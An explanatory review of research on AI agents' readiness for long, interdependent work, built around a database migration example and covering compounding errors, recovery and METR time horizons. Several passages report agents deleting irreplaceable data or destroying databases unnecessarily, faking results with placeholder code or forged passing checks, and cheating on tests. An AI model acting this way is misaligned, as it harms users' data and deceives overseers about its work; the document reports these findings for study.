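# Judging whether AI agents are ready for long, interdependent work

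## What makes a workload long and interdependent, and what does readiness mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal. It may run commands, search files, fill in web forms or edit a database, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Developers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and quick to mark. Much paid work takes longer to mark, runs for hours or days, and has later parts that depend on earlier ones, so an agent with excellent benchmark scores may still do it badly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on this problem. The gap is between a model's skill at single steps and the much smaller set of long jobs that a working system can be trusted to complete.

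### A migration in twelve stages

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The job has twelve stages of about eight actions each, roughly 100 actions in all.

| Stage | Work | What it uses from before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the fields in the old database | – |
| 2 | Find duplicate and incomplete records | The field list |
| 3 | Map each old field to a new one | The field list, the decisions on duplicates |
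| 4 | Write the conversion rules | The map |
| 5 | Convert a sample | The rules |
| 6 | Compare the sample with the originals, correct the rules | The converted sample |
| 7 | Back up the old database, convert everything | The corrected rules |
| 8 | Check totals: customers, invoices, balances | The converted records |
| 9 | Copy over changes made since stage 7 | The checked records |
| 10 | Switch billing to the new database | The up-to-date records |
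| 11 | Run one billing cycle and compare invoices | The switched billing |
| 12 | Retire the old system | A clean billing cycle |

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it can't do any of this by itself. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. In stage 1, the model might write a request for the names of all tables. The harness then sends the query, returns forty names to the model and prompts it again. Each such round is a step. A run is one attempt at the whole task, from stage 1 to wherever the attempt stops, and its full record is a trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An AI agent that books travel may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's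 database holds a reservation. For the migration, the outcome is the state of the new database and of billing.

Writers disagree on whether "agent" includes the harness. Chen and colleagues use the word only for the model and its prompting, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. The disagreement matters little for testing because, as Anthropic points out, anyone who tests an agent tests the model and harness together.

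The migration's interdependence is easiest to see from a mistake. Suppose that in stage 3 the agent maps a pre-tax balance field to an after-tax one. The sample in stage 6 still matches the originals, and the totals in stage 8 agree because both systems contain the same numbers. The error first shows in the invoices of stage 11. If nobody notices it there, customers find it after stage 12, when the old system is gone. The order of the steps also matters. The database failures collected in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) include one in which an agent drops the backup before the transfer has finished, leaving no way to recover when the migration fails.

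### Four meanings of "long"

People who call a task long may have any of four quantities in mind, and the migration scores differently on each.

The best-known trend in the field is based on human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR keeps up to date, rates a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, so staff who have run the old database for years might finish a "two-day" migration in one day. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

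The number of steps is a second measure, and clock time is a third. The two differ sharply in stage 11, which takes the agent only a handful of actions but takes a month at a company that bills monthly. Anthropic used clock time when it reported in February 2026 that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may simply have let the agent run longer. Such a figure therefore reflects how people use an agent at least as much as how hard its tasks are.

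A long task can also require the model to keep track of a lot of text. The model's context window limits how much text it can attend to at once, and developers measure it in tokens (fragments of words). Wang, Wen and colleagues mention Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which a run can exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the volume of text as a sign of a long task. They define long horizon as a property of the task, long context as a property of the model, and long-term memory as a property of the system, and each can vary without the others. A harness that summarises earlier steps can let a model with a short context window work through a long task, but the summary may omit a detail that a later stage needs.

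None of the four quantities measures interdependence. METR deals with it by defining a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. By that rule, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand people or a thousand parallel calls to a model. METR's typical long task is the repeated debugging of a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The migration's length likewise comes from the chain of steps from field list to retired system. Converting 400,000 records instead of 4,000 doesn't make the task longer in this sense, because each record can be converted separately once the rules exist.

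### Counting what a task requires

Wang, Bai and colleagues wanted a measure of length that depends only on the task. For HORIZON, their benchmark of web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, they define a task's intrinsic horizon as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs to complete it. An expert demonstration or a solver can establish this number. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, which include searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. The horizon stays at eight even if a particular agent takes more actions.

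Their second measure, compositional depth, counts nested sub-goals or conditional branches along a path through the task. A purely sequential job has a depth of 1. A job of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3. The migration, as shown in the table, is long but shallow. It becomes deeper once the plan has to include steps for handling a disagreement between the totals in stage 8.

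Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even an optimal agent cannot skip, so the new horizon is the old one plus those steps. If the headphones must also be returnable, the agent has to open the returns policy and confirm the terms, which lengthens the task from eight actions to ten. Breadth extension joins separate tasks, and the new horizon is the sum of their horizons plus the actions needed to switch between them and check that one has not disturbed another. Joining the eight-action purchase to a four-action cancellation of an old order, with one check that the right order was cancelled, gives a horizon of thirteen.

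Breadth extension doesn't fit METR's rule well, because two unrelated errands count as two tasks under METR's definition and only the overhead connects them. The HORIZON experiments used breadth extension for the web and robot tasks and depth extension for the operating-system tasks, and plotted success for both against the same measure, the number of subtasks in the composite. Success fell steeply beyond a fairly small number of extensions. On breadth-extended tasks, this fall may partly reflect that an agent with more errands has more chances to fail one, so depth extension is the closer model of work like the migration.

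The number of steps an agent took is an unreliable measure of how long its task was, partly because failure inflates the count. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that spends 50 actions failing at a simple sub-task as repeatedly failing at a short task. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run of 98 agent actions, almost as many as in the migration. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The two actions that changed anything outside the agent, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person, mattered more than the other 96.

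Skill, by contrast, lowers the step count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) covers a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's model used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. Ranking work by step count would therefore make a stuck agent's work look longer than a skilled agent's. The intrinsic horizon avoids this problem, but it depends on the available tools. An agent allowed to convert every table with one script needs fewer actions than an agent that must edit tables one by one, so the required number of actions means little without a list of the permitted ones.

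Wang, Wen and colleagues call a task long-horizon if success depends on remembering earlier results, keeping dependent parts consistent, or recovering from problems over many rounds of interaction. They set no minimum number of steps. Their test is looser than a step count, but it classifies the migration as long-horizon for the right reason.

### Capability, reliability and readiness

Capability is what an agent can do, and benchmarks usually report it as the average share of tasks solved. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent does it. For example, two agents might each convert 90% of a company's customer records correctly, but one always fails on foreign addresses and only on those, while the other fails on a random tenth. They have the same capability score, but the company can send the foreign records to a clerk if it uses the first agent, whereas it can't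 predict which records the second will get wrong.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. It assesses whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts, whether it holds up when wording or tools change, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how much harm its failures do. The overall score excludes harm because an average would hide rare catastrophes. On this account, even high capability does not guarantee reliability, and a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits.

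Readiness is a further claim about a whole system, which includes a specific model, its harness, its permissions and its reviewers. A system is ready if it can take on a stated kind of work at a stated level of autonomy, and the owner can bear the consequences of its errors.

ARC Prize's results show how much a score can depend on the harness. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved. It scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The tests are closed puzzle games, and ARC Prize warns that they lack the open-endedness of real work, so the gap may be a different size there. But surely the same model could still pass with one harness and fail with another. Safety also depends on the model's surroundings. Anthropic notes that a poorly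 configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine the safety of a well-trained model.

Wang, Wen and colleagues define a task by a goal, a set of conditions that must hold throughout, a list of authorised actions and a budget. In the migration, the goal is for billing to run from the new database, and the conditions might be that no customer's balance changes and that a backup exists until stage 12. An agent that edits a balance to reach the goal has completed the task but violated a condition. If the agent instead stops at stage 8 because the totals disagree, and calls a person, it has not completed the task, but it has ended safely if the specification allows for that.

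Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without its user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats it as separate from capability, since a designer can restrict a strong agent or let a weak one act freely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades autonomy by whether the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If the company's database administrator were an approver, the agent would contact them before switching billing over, or when it got stuck. As an observer, the administrator would have activity logs and an emergency off switch. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) concludes that an agent's capability should be one factor in how much autonomy an organisation allows it.

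The same success rate can mean different things depending on the consequences of errors. Suppose a specialist takes an hour on a smaller job, mapping one table's fields, and an agent gets it right 90% of the time. The specialist alone needs 100 hours for 100 tables. If the agent drafts the maps and the specialist spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks take about 17 hours and redoing the ten bad maps takes 10. This saves about 73 hours, provided the specialist spots every bad map. Without the specialist, the company saves all 100 hours at first, but ten wrong maps flow into billing. If each takes 20 hours to trace and repair, the repairs take 200 hours, twice the time saved.

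More generally, if each task saves one hour and each uncaught error wastes C hours, leaving the agent unattended saves time only if its failure rate is below 1/C. At 20 hours per error, the agent must succeed more than 95% of the time, and at 100 hours, more than 99%. Some errors, such as deleting the only correct copy of the records, can't sensibly be measured in hours. Rabanser and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. They also warn that good reliability scores aren't sufficient for deployment, since an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

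A claim of readiness for the migration might be that a named model in a named harness is ready to carry out stages 1 to 9 alone, on customer databases of up to 200 fields. The claim would assume that the model's credentials let it read the old database and write to the new one, but not access billing. It would also assume that an administrator carries out stage 10, checks the invoices in stage 11 and decides on stage 12, and that until that decision the company can return to the old system within an hour. Evidence for this claim would not apply to the same model with billing credentials, or to a weekend run with no administrator on duty.

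## Why do agents that manage short tasks fail on long ones?

Suppose the agent in the migration gets each of its roughly 100 actions right 99% of the time. It would look nearly perfect on a test of single actions. But if any wrong action spoils the migration, its chance of success is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such migrations, it would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred actions to about one in a thousand.

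### The arithmetic of dependent steps

If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Steps at which success falls to 90% |
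|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When an agent's accuracy on each step is already close to 100%, halving its error rate doubles the length of task it can complete. Improving from 99% to 99.5% has this effect, but would look like noise on a benchmark of single steps. The next doubling takes only a quarter of a percentage point, and the one after that an eighth. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the length of task an agent can complete keeps growing exponentially, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

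Fixing mistakes before they do any harm helps an agent as much as not making them. If the agent catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes in time, an error rate of 1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. But the agent has to catch the mistakes that matter. The sample comparison in stage 6 of the migration, for example, catches garbled dates but not the wrongly mapped tax field.

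The 37% figure assumes that each step has the same chance of going wrong whatever happened before it, that no mistake is ever repaired, and that every step is necessary. The first two assumptions need evidence, and the last is plainly too strict for most work. If the agent mistypes a query, the database returns an error message and the agent sends the query again. If only 30 of the 100 actions could spoil the migration, 99% accuracy per step would give a 74% chance of success.

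### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues suspected that many language models fail on long tasks because they make mistakes while carrying out steps they know how to do, though researchers have often taken such failures as a sign that models can't reason or plan. To isolate execution, they built a task that gives the model all the knowledge it needs in the prompt, as a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. The model also doesn't have to plan, because in each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

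Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) were given this task and told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. The smaller models could already do a single step, but the larger ones kept doing it correctly for much longer, so the extra size improved reliability.

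Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell over successive turns, so the assumption of a constant error rate does not hold here.

Accuracy might fall because the conversation is long or because it contains mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the model's past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to predict which text is likely to come next, and another wrong sum is likely after a page of wrong sums.

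Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but got worse as the history filled with errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering avoided this decline. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, and because the models don't see their earlier reasoning and so work out each turn afresh.

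Frontier models took a harder version with many words in a single turn. Each model's score was the largest number of words for which it gave the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 scored 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 432, Grok 4 scored 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 didn't get past six. By the formula above, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's to about one in 2,000. None of these models is newer than 2025, and the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes only from the Qwen3 family.

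Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also reduced self-conditioning, but this works because a running total depends only on the last total, whereas the migration agent still needs its stage 2 decisions about duplicates. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

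It is harder to establish how much self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like an agent repeating its own mistakes. They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is often subjective.

HORIZON, a benchmark of lengthened tasks from Wang, Bai and colleagues, is a rougher test but uses more realistic work. It comprises 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 (one caption names two older models for the same runs), of which 36% succeeded. Success fell most steeply in the robot tasks, where the model directs two simulated arms that move coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks, then in 41%, 26% and 7% as they grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each subtask had failed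 independently 7% of the time, GPT-5-mini's success rate would have fallen to 41% only after about twelve subtasks, but success on the robot tasks collapsed after minimal lengthening.

Length does not explain all of this fall, though. In the robot tasks, the model writes out every movement before the simulator executes any of them, so it gets no feedback when something goes wrong. One plan sends an arm to pick up a second cube while its gripper is still holding the first. A person who had to write such a plan without seeing the table might do the same. For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were presumably luck, so part of the later fall would have appeared even if they had only rerun the short tasks.

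### Errors come in clusters

Testing whether errors are independent requires marking the individual steps of real runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,518 runs. In 1,851 runs, which the paper calls computer use, an agent worked on tasks by typing commands in a terminal. In another 565, it repaired faults reported in real software, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Most came from 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

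A step counts as an error if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes something, as opposed to just reading a file.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, without the benefit of hindsight.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Rahman and colleagues judge each step locally and allow for a later step to offset the error, although the last condition, read strictly, would make recovery impossible. The first mistake is the earliest step that meets the conditions. Two annotators looked for it independently in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is what chance would produce, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake, which is good for a judgement of this kind. For the biology runs, they could see suggestions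 from an AI judge, which may have raised agreement a little. The team took the labels for the remaining steps of the software and terminal runs from existing datasets, then checked and standardised them.

The labels show that errors are far from independent. In software work, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, or roughly 14 times as often. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, a difference of roughly 11 times.

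By the team's totals, about 11% of all steps in the terminal runs were wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, only about 3% of average-length runs would have been error-free, but 55% were. In the software runs, about 4% of steps were wrong, which would leave 27% of average-length runs error-free, but 54% were. So errors cluster in some runs and are absent from others. Raising an agent's average accuracy per step to the power of n, the number of steps, therefore underestimates how many runs stay error-free and hides how badly the others go once they start to go wrong.

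This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a hard task or a weak model would also produce many mistakes in the same run. Two AI judges classified each mistake as fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. By the main judge's count, the fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. That supports a causal reading as far as the judges can be trusted, and their agreement on this question was moderate (a kappa of 0.64). The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is clearer evidence of cause because they changed only the history, but the tasks were simple sums.

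In real work, a mistake can also spread without self-conditioning. When the migration agent maps a field wrongly in stage 3, it saves the wrong map in a file and bases the stage 4 conversion rules on it. Even a model that ignored its past errors would build on that file. Reasoning afresh at every step doesn't help if the agent never rechecks the map.

### Recovery depends on feedback

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite a first mistake. Of the roughly 1,120 runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5% recovered. In 38.5%, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong, and in 72.6% the agent carried on acting, or declared the task complete, without correcting the mistake. They call the combination of no recovery, no detection and carrying on the signature of long-horizon failure, but only 13.7% of these runs showed all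 three. When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. They noticed unprompted in about one run in seven.

The average combines very different results for software repair and terminal work. In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects come with tests that fail after a bad change and pass once it is repaired. Many terminal tasks have no comparable check, so an agent that notices a mistake may be unable to tell whether its next attempt has fixed it.

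Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether agents recovered from it. In terminal work, agents recovered in 18% of the runs in which they noticed the mistake and 16% of those in which they didn't. In software work, they recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed (slightly above the overall 72%, so this comparison must use a somewhat different set of runs). When the two kinds of work are pooled, noticing appears to make recovery less likely, but only because most of the noticing happens in terminal work, where recovery is rare.

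The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by rerunning software tasks without their tests, and the tasks differ in other ways too. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. Their data can hardly separate the effect of the task from that of the harness, because only one of the four harnesses they compare ran both software and terminal tasks. The harness had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores, which is a reason for caution about their conclusion.

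The recovery figures also leave out many failures. The annotators found no single decisive mistake in 588 runs, 43% of those that failed. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually. Their counts imply that about four in ten of the runs with no marked mistake failed anyway. The arithmetic of dependent steps can't account for these failures, because under it 100 acceptable steps always add up to a completed task. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and detection directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest, and their preprint still has unfilled placeholders where some of the supporting analysis should be.

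An unrepaired mistake is also hard to see from the end of a run. The last step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, so a company that read only its migration agent's final messages would have little warning. Even AI judges that read whole runs found the first mistake in fewer than a third of them.

### Which mistakes start a failure

An agent's first mistake is more often an error of reasoning or planning than a faulty action, although faulty actions are more common overall. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes and found that errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeats of something that had already failed, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. For example, an agent might assume that a certain version of a tool is installed, and then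 issue one command after another that can't work. A developer who counts error messages will see the failed commands but may miss the assumption that caused them.

After people had located the mistakes, an AI judge sorted them using a codebook of 88 types in ten families. A second judge agreed reasonably well with the first on the family (kappa = 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only about families.

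Wang, Bai and colleagues also found that planning errors were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 95% of failures in robot tasks, 79% in database tasks, 75% in web tasks and 37% in operating-system tasks. The robot figure is less striking than it looks because the model only had to write a plan in those tasks.

Memory is a less consistent cause of failure. HORIZON distinguishes two ways of losing information. In a memory limitation, the information has dropped out of the model's context or a summary. In what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting, the information is still there but the model ignores it, as when a shopping agent filters for new items and much later puts a renewed one in the basket. Memory limitations caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude Sonnet 4 failed more often because it misjudged the state of its environment (33%) or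 the instruction (17%). In the data from Rahman and colleagues, memory and context faults made up 1.2% of all mistakes. A harness with better memory might therefore help one model a lot and barely help another.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This may well be true, since a longer task needs a larger plan and produces more text to keep track of. But they report the share of each type of failure by domain and by model, pooling tasks of all lengths, so readers can't check how the shares change with length.

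Their labels also come from an AI judge, which they validated on only 40 of the 1,995 failed runs, about 2%. Two experts who labelled these runs independently agreed with each other less (kappa 0.61) than the judge agreed with one human annotator (0.84). Forty runs can hardly have tested the rarer of the seven categories. The categories are also hard to tell apart. Wang, Bai and colleagues print two very similar episodes in which an agent reads the total of a cancelled order ($365.42) and then goes to the video games page without reporting it. They use one to illustrate a memory limitation and the other to illustrate an accumulation of earlier errors.

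HORIZON's judge assigned that second category, accumulated error, to 0.1% of operating-system failures and to none elsewhere, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that most mistakes late in a run were consequences of earlier ones. These findings are compatible because HORIZON's judge identifies the cause nearest the turning point of a failed run, while Rahman and colleagues classify every mistake in it. For example, an early planning error followed by twenty futile commands is a planning failure in HORIZON and a long cascade in the other dataset.

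### Damage in runs scored as solved

So far, "success" has meant that the final state passed the benchmark's check. Rahman and colleagues also looked for harm done along the way, in both solved and failed runs. In one run, the disk filled up while the agent was building a software project. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. It then finished the job, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

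The audit used an AI judge to assess suspect actions in the context of the whole run. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of disk space or its context was filling up. Longer runs therefore give agents more chances to do damage as well as to fail.

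Only a few of these actions were in successful runs. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 runs scored as solved had done something destructive and irreversible. That is about 1% at most, but the migration's owner could hardly accept a 1% chance of losing the customer records, and a pass mark can't reveal that risk. The step labels didn't help much either, since 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps labelled correct. The labels are based on whether a step leads away from a solution, so a step that deletes somebody's experiment to free disk space can be labelled correct.

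Some agents also faked their results by writing placeholder code, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. Rahman and colleagues found this mostly in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check would expose the fake. Honest mistakes are also hardest to detect in these tasks, so a high success rate on them is weaker evidence than the same rate on software with good tests.

### More errors or fewer recoveries?

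Longer tasks contain more errors, if only because they have more steps. Whether the error rate per step also rises during a task depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues showed that it does for models that answer without reasoning, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. For models that reason first, the best evidence indicates that earlier mistakes in the context do no harm, at least in simple sums. In real runs, errors cluster heavily regardless of the model, partly because later work builds on earlier results.

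Rahman and colleagues argue that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short ones. Their data can't establish this because they didn't give the same agents short and long versions of the same task, so they can't show that recovery becomes rarer as tasks get longer. They do show that recovery is often poor, and that it varies far more between kinds of work than the agents' error rates would suggest.

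The evidence therefore suggests that agents fail on long tasks both because they make more errors and because they recover from too few, but improving recovery would probably help more. The migration agent with 99% accuracy per step avoids mistakes altogether in 37% of migrations. Assuming that recovery rates from these much shorter runs also apply to migrations, an agent that recovers from a first mistake 19% of the time, as in terminal work, would complete 49% overall. Halving its error rate would raise that to 68%, while keeping the same error rate and raising recovery to the 72% seen in software repair would raise it to 82%. The cheaper option for the company may be to add a test invoice after stage 5, which would expose the wrong tax field while the agent can still correct the map.

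## How fast is the length of task that agents can finish growing?

An agent's errors and recoveries together determine how long a task it can finish. METR measures their combined effect with its time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and has estimated it for models released since 2019. On METR's software tasks, the best agents' time horizon has doubled every three to seven months, depending on which models and tasks the calculation includes. This growth is much better established than the current time horizon, because few of METR's tasks are still too hard for the best agents of 2026.

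### From passes and failures to a horizon

Most of the published horizons are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that would take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR groups them into about 80 families of similar tasks. Most (157) come from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 are very short software tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the agent has to optimise something. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks in METR's collection, in which the agent must write functions that process payments and avoid duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes.

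To get these human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates the time.

METR then uses a separate set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the model, and runs the model on every task in the suite six to eight times independently. Each run either passes or fails. Language models and keyword searches flag runs where the model may have cheated by passing without doing the task as intended. Several people review the flagged runs and change the score where necessary.

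The last step fits a curve to the results. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task depends only on the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A task from a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so sixteen similar tasks count as four. The formula can be rearranged to give the horizon for any success rate p:

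Horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. For p = 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of 11 hours 59 minutes and a slope of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 719 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be about three hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
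|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The last row is pure extrapolation, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

An agent with a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do its two-hour job therefore learns little from the average success rate on two-hour jobs, because success depends mostly on the particular task.

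### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | Before |
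| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable at this length | After |

The correction removed a penalty on steep slopes that METR's curve fitting had mistakenly included until 3 March 2026, and which had made every curve a little too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The increase in horizon from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was therefore probably a little larger than it looks in the table.

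METR published three doubling times when it released the suite in January 2026, before the correction. The table compares them with those from the previous suite of 170 tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 165 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 17 times |

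The figure since 2019 combines results from two task suites, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old values. The other two use only models that METR tested on the new tasks, so they rest on fewer data points. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Starting from 12 hours, the task length would reach about 44 hours after a year at the slowest rate, 83 at the middle one and 200 at the fastest. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, estimates the recent rate at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

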